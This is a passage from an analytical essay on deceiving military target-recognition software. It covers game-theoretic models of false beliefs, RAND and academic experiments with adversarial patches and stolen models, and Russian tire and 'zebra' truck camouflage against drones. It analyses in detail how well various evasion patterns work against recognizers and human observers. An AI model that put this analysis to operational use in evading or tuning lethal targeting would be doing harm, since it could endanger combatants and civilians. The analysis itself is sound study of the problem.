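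Swap learning corrects how a player ranks outcomes they already know about. A player who encounters an option missing from their game must instead add it. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, calls this discovery and reserves "learning" for discarding possibilities. In his simplest example, an employer delegates a task to a worker without knowing about one of the worker's three possible actions. The worker takes that action, gaining 10 and leaving the employer with nothing. Existing solution concepts all predict this result, but Schipper argues that it is not a real equilibrium, because the employer now knows about the action and will not delegate again.

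Schipper calls a game self-destroying when playing it reveals something a player had overlooked. The French game of 1940 fits this description, since the first German use of the Ardennes route revealed what the French had left out. Schipper also proves that from any finite game of this kind, rational play can lead to one in which nobody discovers anything more. That final game may still leave out some options, because nobody discovers an overlooked option if no player has a reason to use it.

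### Beliefs that nobody tests

Economists approached the same problem by asking what players can observe. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) describe an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Players can still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had played differently, and repeating the game doesn't correct these beliefs because the players never see the events that would contradict them.

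The German decision to keep the 15th Army at Calais partly fits this definition. As long as the army stayed, nothing tested the expectation that the Allies would land there if the army left. The expected date of the landing was easier to test, because each week of July without an invasion was evidence against it.

Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium assumes players see how the game ended each time. Armies often lack this information. A drone's video may stop at impact, so the pilot knows the drone hit something shaped like a gun but not whether it was a real gun. With less feedback, more false beliefs are consistent with everything the player has seen.

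### The best of the wrong models

Players in a self-confirming equilibrium may have the right model of the game and lack only the data to settle some question. Other players would stay wrong even with unlimited data, because none of the models they consider is true. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium that covers both cases.

A player sees a signal s, takes an action x and observes a consequence y. Let σ(x | s) be the probability that the player takes action x after signal s, and let Q_σ(y | s, x) be the true probability of y when all players follow their strategies. The player considers a set of models Θ, and each model θ in it gives its own probability Q_θ(y | s, x). The mismatch between a model and the data is

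K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) · σ(x | s) · Q_σ(y | s, x) · ln [Q_σ(y | s, x) / Q_θ(y | s, x)],

where p(s) is the probability of the signal and the sum covers every s, x and y. This is a weighted form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution fits another. It is zero for a model that fits perfectly.

The strategies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player has a belief μ over their models that meets two conditions:

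1. μ(θ) > 0 only if θ has the smallest K(σ, θ) of all the models in Θ.
2. σ(x | s) > 0 only if x gives the highest expected payoff under μ.

In this equilibrium, players do what is best according to the model that best fits their data, and their own actions help produce those data. The term σ(x | s) weights each action by how often the player takes it, so a model can be completely wrong about an action the player never takes without fitting any worse. If Θ includes the true model, the definition reduces to self-confirming equilibrium, and to Nash equilibrium if the data also rule out every other model.

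*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) uses a coin to show what happens when Θ leaves out the truth. The coin is fair, but the player considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. With more tosses, the player grows ever more certain of 0.6, the closest of the four to the true value of 0.5. If the player considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, the player's belief swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

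Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn in this way settle into a pattern of behavior, the pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though they may never settle. They also require the players' models to give every possible event some probability, however small. The French game of 1940 fails this requirement because it gave the Ardennes attack no probability. Some false models last longer than others partly because a model that rules out an event fails the first time the event occurs, while players whose model allows for it can put it down to bad luck.

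### A shooter with and without damage assessment

The gunner in the earlier example gains 100 from killing a real target and loses 20 for each shot fired. Every shot hits, so shooting is worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of the contacts are real. If only 10 percent are real but the gunner believes that 90 percent are, the gunner expects a net gain of 70 per shot but takes an average net loss of 10.

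Without damage assessment, the gunner sees only that each shot hit. Hits are equally likely on guns and dummies, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 90 percent after one shot and after a thousand. (Esponda and Pouzo's main definition assumes that players observe their own payoffs, which this gunner does not. They treat the other case in an appendix.)

Now suppose that a second drone inspects every wreck and always recognizes plywood. Suppose also that the gunner's initial belief carries as much weight as ten earlier inspections that found nine guns and one dummy. If a tenth of the next n strikes hit real guns, the gunner's estimate of the share of real targets becomes

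(9 + 0.1n) / (10 + n),

which falls to 20 percent after 70 strikes. The gunner has lost 700 by then and stops shooting.

When the gunner stops shooting, the inspections also stop. If the deceiver then replaces 15 of every 90 dummies with real guns, 25 percent of the contacts are real and each shot would gain 5 on average. The contacts look the same from the air, and the gunner no longer produces the wrecks that would reveal the change. Damage assessment corrected an earlier false belief that had lasted while the gunner was shooting, but a new one now lasts because the gunner has stopped. Economists have long known that rational people can be left with wrong beliefs when experiments are costly.

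The inspection must also be accurate. If it identifies a struck dummy with probability w and otherwise counts it as a gun, the apparent share of real targets is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − w). A gunner who takes the reports at face value stops shooting only if w is above 89 percent. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) models players who likewise correct their picture of the game as new information arrives, without questioning its accuracy.

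Damage assessment can also mislead a gunner who has never thought of dummies. Suppose this gunner believes that every contact is a gun, and that each hit destroys it with some unknown probability θ. In fact, 30 percent of the contacts are guns that explode at the first hit, and the rest are dummies that never explode. The best-fitting θ is the number of explosions divided by the number of shots, which depends on how often the gunner shoots again at contacts that did not explode. If the gunner does so with a share f of them,

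θ = 0.3 / (1 + 0.7f).

| Unexploded contacts shot again | Best-fitting θ | Gain the gunner expects per shot | Actual gain per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 71% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 18% | −2 | −4 |

A gunner who fires once at each contact thinks a second shot would be worth 10, but it would be wasted, since only dummies fail to explode. A gunner who always fires twice sees so few explosions that no shot seems worthwhile. The middle row is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the gunner is indifferent about shooting and the wasted second shots cancel the entire gain from the first ones.

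That equilibrium is fragile because if the estimate dips slightly below 20 percent, the gunner stops shooting and collects no more data. The gunner then spares real guns that are worth shooting at and blames the ammunition, much as some participants in the Tularosa pilot studies blamed their tools. The estimate of θ may fit the explosions well overall while the gunner fails to notice that second shots never work. Someone who compared first and second shots could discover the dummies without inspecting any wrecks.

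### A recognizer retrained on its own strikes

A recognizer that developers retrain on its own field data resembles a player in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The set Θ corresponds to all the versions of the network that training could produce with its fixed list of classes. Training usually minimizes the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network, so training selects for the best fit in the same sense. The data also depend on the system's own actions if they come only from objects that its drones attacked.

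If developers use the network's own output as labels, each plywood gun it mistakes for a real one enters the training data labeled as a gun, and retraining makes the network more confident in the error. This is worse than a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the data at least come from the world rather than from the network's own output.

If inspectors supply the labels but the list has no class for dummies, the developers may mark struck dummies as background. Suppose the network cannot tell dummies from guns in the images, and a share r of the examples are real. The score q that minimizes

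−r · ln q − (1 − r) · ln(1 − q)

is q = r. With one real gun in ten, the retrained network gives guns and dummies alike a score of 0.1, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 drops them all. The confidence score now reflects the share of real targets, which it did not do before, but it reflects the share in the training data. It won't change when the enemy brings up more guns.

The analogy fails in other respects. Developers set the recognizer's threshold and officers decide where to send the drones, so the recognizer does not choose actions to maximize a payoff. Training may also stop at a version that is not the best fit. Most importantly, developers can add a class for dummies, whereas Esponda and Pouzo hold Θ fixed and assume that players never doubt it. Their 2026 chapter lists the question of which wrong models persist, and why, as open.

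### How long deception should last

These models were not built for decoys and camouflage, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them except where a source is named.

Concealing a real object should work for longer than displaying a fake one. When a drone flies past a camouflaged gun, neither the pilot nor the software records a mistake, and the image does not become a training example. A struck decoy leaves a wreck that can be inspected. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of exposing the design, the chance that it is still secret falls below one half after 14 strikes. *Supplement to "Berk–Nash Equilibrium"* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) contains a commercial parallel, a trading model in which the data show the value of the goods only if a trade takes place and otherwise show a symbol for no trade. The prediction assumes that the hidden object stays inactive. A gun that fires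 reveals its position however good its net is, while a decoy can stand for months if nobody inspects what the drones hit.

Decoys should therefore keep working longest against attackers who learn least from their strikes, such as those whose drones lose the video link before impact. Better damage assessment should shorten the useful life of a particular design more than it reduces the use of decoys in general, because knowing that decoys exist is not enough to tell them from real targets.

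Exposing a decoy should change the deception without ending it. A victim who finds plywood in the wreckage moves from level 1 of the hypergame to level 2, where the deceiver who planned the decoys already is. The victim then has to estimate how many of the remaining contacts are real, as the receiver in a signaling game does. Sasaki and Kijima likewise expect that players may move to a higher-level hypergame or to a kind of Bayesian game after a surprise. Decoys then lose some but not all of their value, as in Kuhle's model of scouting.

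The deceiver may not notice that its decoys have been recognized. An army that has recognized a decoy design can keep attacking a few of the decoys with cheap weapons so that the deceiver keeps building them. The deceiver then holds the false belief, which lasts, as such beliefs usually do, because the opponent does what the deceiver expects. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, study a related case, in which players learn while mistaken about both the world and the other player's bias.

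Where software selects the targets, the discovery of a decoy should change people's judgments before it changes the software's output. An officer who reads one inspection report can stop trusting gun-shaped contacts in a sector the same day, but the recognizer must be retrained. Until then, a decoy that no longer deceives the staff can still draw drones that attack without their approval.

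## Recognition networks as the deceived party

The French staff of 1940 and the German staff of 1944 are easy to model as players in a game because they had options, preferences and beliefs about the enemy. A recognizer has none of these; its developers fix its rules before the battle, and a person or another program usually acts on its output. Theorists can treat it as a detector with fixed error rates, as a strategy its designer has committed to, or as the source of its owner's perceptual game.

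### Where a recognizer fits in a game

The detector model comes from the honeypot games. An officer who knows the recognizer's error rates and the share of dummies can calculate how far to trust a label, as the gunner did with a device that flagged decoys. This makes the model easy to use, but it does not explain the error rates, which change with distance, light and the design of the dummy.

The strategy model treats the recognizer as a rule that somebody has chosen. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022) makes the classifier the defender, although a classifier doesn't choose anything. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), a defender decides how to classify, knowing that the attacker is pursuing goals. A classifier whose boundary between two classes has a fixed shape, such as a straight line, will be suboptimal however well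 its developers train it, unless the attacker's rewards have the same shape. Developers should therefore consider what an enemy would gain by crossing the boundary, which ordinary training doesn't account for.

Commitment adds a further problem. Once thousands of drones carry the same network, an enemy who obtains a copy can design against it. Suppose a pattern designed for network A makes A miss a truck 80 percent of the time and makes network B miss it 80τ percent of the time, where τ measures how well patterns transfer. If every drone carries A, the truck escapes 80 percent of the time. If half the drones carry B, and patterns designed for B work equally well in reverse, either pattern succeeds at an average rate of

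(80 + 80τ)/2 = 40(1 + τ) percent.

Mixing the networks halves the enemy's success to 40 percent if there is no transfer between them, but has no effect if transfer is perfect. The model thus explains why an army might keep its software secret and varied. It is less useful for explaining errors that nobody chose, because a designer selects a network without knowing all its weaknesses.

The third model comes from Kulkarni and Fu's hypergames on graphs, in which some labels on the victim's map are wrong. If an army builds its map from drone images, the recognizer supplies the labels. The recognizer's owner holds the beliefs in this model, so the recognizer needs none. An owner who trusts every label is at level 1, while one who knows that the software confuses dummies with guns can be at level 2, even if the labels are just as wrong.

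This model leaves out how often each label is wrong, and it assumes that an object gets the same label at every look. It also adds little for a drone that selects its own target, because nobody interprets the label before the drone strikes. The detector model describes that drone better.

### How a recognizer differs from a commander

A recognition network cannot ask why the enemy has left a gun in plain view, as a commander may. In this it is like the unsuspecting player in Kuhle's model of scouting, whom decoys hurt most.

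A recognition network's list of classes is also fixed, which can do harm even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, explains the failure using the official investigation. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it treated anything labeled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it also deleted the record of where the object had been. The label changed at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, so the software never detected that the woman was crossing the car's path, whereas a human driver could have seen her moving without being sure what she was.

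Every copy of a recognizer makes the same mistake on the same image, whereas two officers looking at the same photograph might disagree. Suppose a recognizer misses a fifth of all trucks. If its misses were independent, adding a second drone would reduce the share missed by both to 4 percent. But if the recognizer always misses one paint scheme, and a fifth of the trucks have it, a second drone with the same recognizer finds none of the trucks the first one missed.

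A recognizer changes only when developers retrain or replace it, but this can happen quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing it as a software update takes hours, while training personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the error is much less predictable because it depends on luck and spot checks.

The enemy may also be able to test its deceptions on a captured copy of the recognition program. It could show the program ten thousand photographs of its own trucks and record which ones fool it, which no army could do with a captured general. Such access is possible, since Ukrainian investigators have already read the code on an unencrypted module from a Russian drone.

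### The RAND experiments

Zhang and colleagues studied how much these weaknesses would matter in war. In their scenario, the US military searches for a valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small part of the data, so software searches all of it and people check what the software finds. The enemy can hide the object or flood the checkers with decoys, but the study covers only hiding. This arrangement favors hiding because the checkers may recognize a false alarm, but nobody reviews what the software misses.

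To measure the value of a stolen copy of a network, researchers used a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. It classified 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker then altered the pictures digitally, with varying knowledge of the network.

| What the attacker has | Network's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the network | 8% |
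| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with an exact copy of the network cut accuracy by 65 percentage points, and one with neither the data nor the design still cut it by 55. This gives a rough estimate for τ of 55/65, or 0.85, so mixing two networks would lower the enemy's success in the earlier example only from 80 to 74 percent. Zhang and colleagues caution that the pictures are very uniform, which may have made the attacker's substitute network unusually similar to the original.

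They also tested a defense against theft, in which the owner divides the training data among several networks, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. Networks each trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 percent accurate on pictures altered by an attacker without a copy of the network. A single network trained on all the data scored 18 percent against that attacker and 8 percent against an attacker with a copy. If the probability of theft is t, the single network's expected accuracy is 18 − 10t percent, so keeping spares is better only if t is above 60 to 80 percent, even if the owner notices every theft at once.

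Patterns printed and placed on a real vehicle were much less reliable than patterns added digitally to images. The researchers used a drone to film a Jeep driving through scrub and desert from heights of up to 400 feet. They tested three recognizers and gave the attacker complete knowledge of each. Digital patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patterns on the Jeep sometimes made the software split it into two objects, but this effect disappeared when the drone was above about 100 feet (30 meters). The report gives no detection rates for the flights. None of the recognizers had a class for Jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a pattern.

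Small metal reflectors appear as bright spots on radar. In simulated tests, placing them on vehicles lowered a recognizer's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, while scattering them at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the recognizer scored 56. A human analyst would also have known where to look from the bright spots.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because they were hard to use and simpler methods often worked better. In their tests on recorded speech, for example, lowering the sampling rate cut a program's accuracy in identifying speakers from 82 to 32 percent, while a sophisticated attack designed for neural networks cut it only to 70. They recommended combining several kinds of sensor, protecting training data and network parameters, and monitoring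 for signs of an attack.

Two of their supporting arguments are weaker than the evidence from the flights. The first is that, at 30 frames a second, software would identify a vehicle every 3.3 seconds even if a pattern worked 99 percent of the time. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the same pattern could fool the software in all of them. The second is that hiding from distant aircraft might take patterns the size of football fields. But distance matters mainly because it makes the vehicle smaller in the image, and a long lens that enlarges the vehicle enlarges the pattern too.

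The scenario also involves surveillance, usually from far away, whereas an attack drone flies right up to its target. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone covers the last 30 meters in about a second. A pattern that works only within that distance would take effect too late to hide a truck from the search, but it might disrupt the final guidance if the software has to recognize the truck again.

### Printed patterns on cars

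Newer physical tests have not settled the matter. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results from 7,351 frames of three real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 meters up. Some cars had a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof, and others had printed strips on the ground around them. The recognizer was YOLOv3, an older relative of YOLOv8.

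The roof pattern lowered the recognizer's average confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its level without a pattern, depending on the car, the place and the light. The strips lowered it to 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another. In digital tests, the strips had lowered confidence more than the roof pattern did, so a digital ranking of designs may not hold outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoiled their effect, while the roof pattern moved with the car.

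These figures measure confidence, not how many cars the recognizer missed. Woo and Lee give detection scores only for the digital tests. The score was 56 without a pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the designed one. The random pattern therefore lowered the score by about 70 percent as much as the designed one did, although Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the design. They report no outdoor test with a random pattern. Their table of physical results also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, who put patterns on and around cars, so the measurements may be several years older than the paper.

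Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used a control decal for comparison throughout their simulations. They designed a roof decal against two networks and tested it on others. The next table gives the share of vehicles that each network detected without a decal but missed with one.

| Network | With the designed decal | With a control decal of the same size |
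|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (known to the designers) | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| RetinaNet (known to the designers) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The first three networks label every pixel, and the last three, like most of the recognizers described so far, draw boxes around objects. Against the box-drawing networks, the decal did little more than any object of its size would have. Transfer between networks was also erratic. The decal worked best on DeepLabv3, which it was not designed to fool, and hardly at all on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of a network it was designed to fool. An army that knew this could install SegFormer-B2 alone, which would protect it better than a mixture of the two SegFormers.

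Viewing the vehicles from above made a large difference. From nearly overhead, SegFormer-B0 missed 69 percent of them at heights of 19 to 30 meters, 18 percent at 30 to 40 meters, 7 percent at 40 to 50 meters, and 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters. The sharp drop above 30 meters roughly matches the 30-meter limit in the Jeep test.

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that corresponded to real flying heights. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, RetinaNet found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of failing 21 times in a row, so the test cannot rule out the 12.1 percent rate that the researchers expected from simulation. The decal succeeded once at a simulated height below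 that range.

Outdoor tests show that a printed pattern can lower one recognizer's confidence, but neither 2026 paper shows that such patterns reduce the share of full-size vehicles detected outdoors. Neither paper tests whether a printed pattern that fools one recognizer also fools another. Soldiers in Ukraine have nonetheless painted patterns on real trucks.

### Ships and aircraft on a screen

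For ships and aircraft, the experiments are older and entirely digital. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues added striped patterns to photographs of frigates so that networks would label them civilian. They first confirmed that the networks still recognized the frigates when a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship was put in the same place. A pattern designed for one network easily fooled that network. A pattern designed against four networks together worked against a wider range of networks, but it was meant only to lower their confidence, and the tests used six pictures of frigates.

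Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, altered five photographs of aircraft. The detection score was 99.99 without a patch, about 69 with a plain white or black one and 6.71 with their best design. They made a separate patch for each photograph, which is much easier than making one that works everywhere, but an air force can't repaint an aircraft for each photograph the enemy takes. Shrestha and colleagues found that printable decals fitted to single images made SegFormer-B0 miss the vehicle in all 24 images, while a single decal used for every image succeeded in 42 percent of them.

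### Two audiences

A pattern that confuses software may attract people's attention. Wise and Plested call earlier aircraft patches conspicuous and too large. They tried to make their own patches harder to see by bringing the colors closer to those of the part of the picture each patch covered, but this made the patches less effective. At a color difference of about 2,600, the detection score was 11. It rose to 36 at a difference of 1,800 and to 68 at 850, almost the same as with a plain white patch. Wise and Plested did not test whether people noticed the patches.

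Whether conspicuousness matters depends on how often people look. Suppose software detects a truck with ordinary camouflage 80 percent of the time, and a person who looks at the image notices it 30 percent of the time. A special pattern lowers the software's rate to 20 percent but raises the person's to 90 percent. If people look at a share h of the images, and their errors are independent of the software's, the chance that someone or something finds the truck is

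- with ordinary camouflage: 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.3h) = 0.8 + 0.06h
- with the special pattern: 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9h) = 0.2 + 0.72h

The pattern is better as long as people look at fewer than 91 percent of the images. It would be an excellent choice in RAND's scenario, where people see only a small share of the data. A pilot steering a drone by its camera sees everything, so h is 1, and the pattern raises the chance of discovery from 86 to 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but the result suggests that the same paint can protect a truck from automated surveillance and make it easier for a drone pilot to find.

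A conspicuous pattern is also a signal. If an army paints only its valuable vehicles, people can use the paint to see which ones to attack, just as the tire tracks revealed the real guns in the earlier example. Painting worthless vehicles too would restore pooling but require more paint. The recognizer would not use the pattern to identify valuable vehicles unless its developers trained it to look for one.

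Ordinary camouflage avoids some of this conflict because it can work on both people and software. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), a study involving the Dutch research institute TNO, compared how well YOLO and human observers detected a person in camouflage clothing moving through rural and urban scenes. Overall, clothing that lowered the software's score also made the person harder for people to detect. At close range, the software seemed sensitive to high-contrast shapes that break up the body's outline. But its scores do not match human performance closely enough to replace human tests. In *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a design thesis with TNO, Duijnhouwer (2026) warns that automated evaluations may not reflect what people see.

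Other researchers have tried from the start to design camouflage that works against both software and people. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, proposed testing each pattern on both to find the best compromise. Hübner and Schwegmann, in *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance*, set the harder goal of confusing more than one network without weakening the camouflage against people. Such a pattern must also transfer between networks, which the results on cars suggest is difficult on its own.

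### The missing hypergame

No one appears to have solved a hypergame against an actual recognizer. The latest version of the survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues, based on a search in April 2026, analyzes 49 studies in fields such as cybersecurity, robotics and communications, but has no category for target recognition. Some studies come close. The honey drones of Wan and colleagues deceive an attacker who follows radio signals, and *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) examines when a player should reveal a hidden sensor. Neither includes software that recognizes objects in images. The studies that include a classifier as a player or a strategy use ordinary games rather than hypergames.

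Researchers could use the hypergame on a graph to close this gap. They would run a real recognizer on images of every relevant state, such as a truck with a given pattern seen from a given height, and use its output as the victim's labels. They would then need to replace the fixed labels with probabilities, because the same truck can receive different labels as a drone approaches.

Suppose a drone using SegFormer-B0 descends from 60 meters to 20 over a vehicle with the simulated decals. The network misses the vehicle 69 percent of the time at the lowest heights but only 4 percent at the greatest, so the chance that it misses the vehicle at every height is at most 4 percent, however closely its errors are related. In most descents, the vehicle would appear on the map first and might disappear later. Software that deletes an object's history when its label changes, as Uber's did, would then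 lose the vehicle, while software that kept the earlier position could still aim at it.

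## Tires on bombers and stripes on trucks, 2023–2026

In late August 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, showed strange coverings on some of the bombers. Sharper images showed they were tires. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tires on top of their fuselages and, in some cases, along their wings. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* describes a smaller aircraft near Voronezh that apparently had tires on it by September 6.

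The images do not show what the tires were for. Some observers thought they gave physical protection against drones. The War Zone argued that Russia wanted to confuse missiles, mainly because of the timing. Crude drones had attacked the base repeatedly before any tires appeared, and Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. The new version flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to find an object that matches a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, and a layer of tires could break up an aircraft's outline in infrared. But the new Neptune had a range of only about 250 miles, so if Russia was worried about that missile, the tires were a precaution.

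A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation. The evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore says that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tires on its wings. Moore probably had the Russian bombers in mind, but the passage doesn't mention Russia or explain why anyone would put tires on a plane. It also concerns software that searches large collections of images, not missile seekers. The remark therefore supports the claim that tires can confuse software, but is weak evidence of what Russia intended.

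If a missile's seeker uses a stored picture, the attacker can replace the picture with one that shows the tires, which should work at least until the ground crew rearranges them. A trained recognizer is harder to update because it needs new labeled examples. Moore complained that this might take six months, after which the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day.

The tires also had drawbacks for Russia. Crews had to take them off before every flight and put them back afterward, and a small drone that might otherwise have done limited damage could set the tires on fire. How well they worked is unknown.

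### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began spreading on social media in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two designs, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of the outside of the trucks, including the wheels. The photographs do not show how many trucks Russia has painted, and *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (SOFX, 2026) reports that the location of the truck it describes is unknown.

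The purpose of the stripes is also inferred, but the inference is stronger than for the tires because Russian military bloggers made it themselves. One wrote that the paint was an attempt to confuse the guidance of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine had been using since the spring. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026), from a Russian outlet, gave the same explanation without citing a source and added that nobody had reported how well the paint worked. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, was one of several analysts France 24 interviewed for *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which Modern Ghana republished. He said the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

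Russia had good reason to look for ways to protect its trucks. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage published on April 13 of a Hornet with automated targeting hitting Russian trucks. In May, the 1st Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard said it was patrolling roads up to 160 kilometers behind the front, according to Militarnyi's *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones* (2026). Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites a group that used public sources to count more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

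The Hornet's degree of autonomy is less clear than Khomenko's title implies. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reports that the Hornet's software can suggest targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, said a human always authorizes the strike. But one operator can supervise several Hornets and may never look at a truck that the software doesn't suggest.

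### Why stripes might work

The striped trucks resemble World War I warships. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle camouflage, which covered ships in bold geometric shapes. A submarine's crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading through a periscope before firing a torpedo, and the shapes made this harder, though they weren't meant to hide the ship.

A recognizer doesn't estimate a truck's heading from the angle of its front end, so stripes would have to affect it in another way. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that networks learn to associate a class of vehicle with its shape, texture, markings and colors. Russian trucks mostly share the same dull paint, so the network learns to associate that paint with them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said dazzle pushes the trucks "out of distribution",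 meaning they no longer look like the training images.

The stripes add strong edges where the network usually detects a plain surface, and they break up edges it would normally detect, such as the outline of the cab. Painting the wheels may also matter, since a row of dark wheels is an obvious sign of a truck. Any of these changes could push the confidence score below the program's threshold.

But a network may still correctly label a truck that is out of distribution if it relies on features the truck keeps, such as its size, its shadow and most of its shape. The tests on cars described above gave mixed results, and none used a truck painted all over.

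Two Majors, a Russian military channel, tested chatbots on a photograph of a striped truck and reported that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok recognized both the truck and the camouflage. The test shows that the stripes leave enough information in a photograph to identify the truck. It is weak evidence of how well the Hornet would do, because a chatbot runs on far larger computers than a drone can carry, and a truck in a social-media photograph is probably much bigger and sharper than one seen from the air.

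It is also unclear when during a flight the stripes should help. The blogger who named the Hornet had its final approach in mind. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely to help a truck avoid detection during the search. Newdick's view seems more plausible for drones whose software only follows an object it has already locked onto. Such software compares each frame with the last, and bold stripes may even make the truck easier to follow.

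### Heat and human eyes

Analysts most often object that the paint would do little against thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Project Ploughshares in Canada, said it would offer very little protection against a drone that mainly detects heat. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express made the same point and added that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, was more cautious, saying the result would depend on the sensors, the software, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal images, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

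His caution is reasonable. The War Zone reports that Russia's Black Sea Fleet had earlier blacked out parts of its ships with paint made to suppress infrared. Even ordinary dark paint warms up more in sunlight than white paint, so the stripes might show faintly in a thermal image on a sunny day, though the engine would still be hot.

Human observers are the other obstacle. Kirill Fedorov, a Russian blogger, considered the paint useless against a manually piloted drone. Newdick warns that it makes trucks far more conspicuous to people than standard paint does, so it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera.

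This depends on how many drones each operator supervises, so stripes could make sense against some drone crews even if they are a mistake against others. In the earlier example, a special pattern made a truck slightly easier for a pilot who saw every image to find. With the same invented rates, if an operator watches four drones and sees a quarter of each one's images, the chance of finding the truck is about 82 percent with ordinary camouflage and 38 percent with the pattern.

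### What the experts disagree about

Humphreys thinks the stripes may work better than many people realize, according to Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* (2026), a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, thinks they won't work at all. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said on army television on June 3, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no hit rates, and a commander would be unlikely to admit publicly that the stripes were working.

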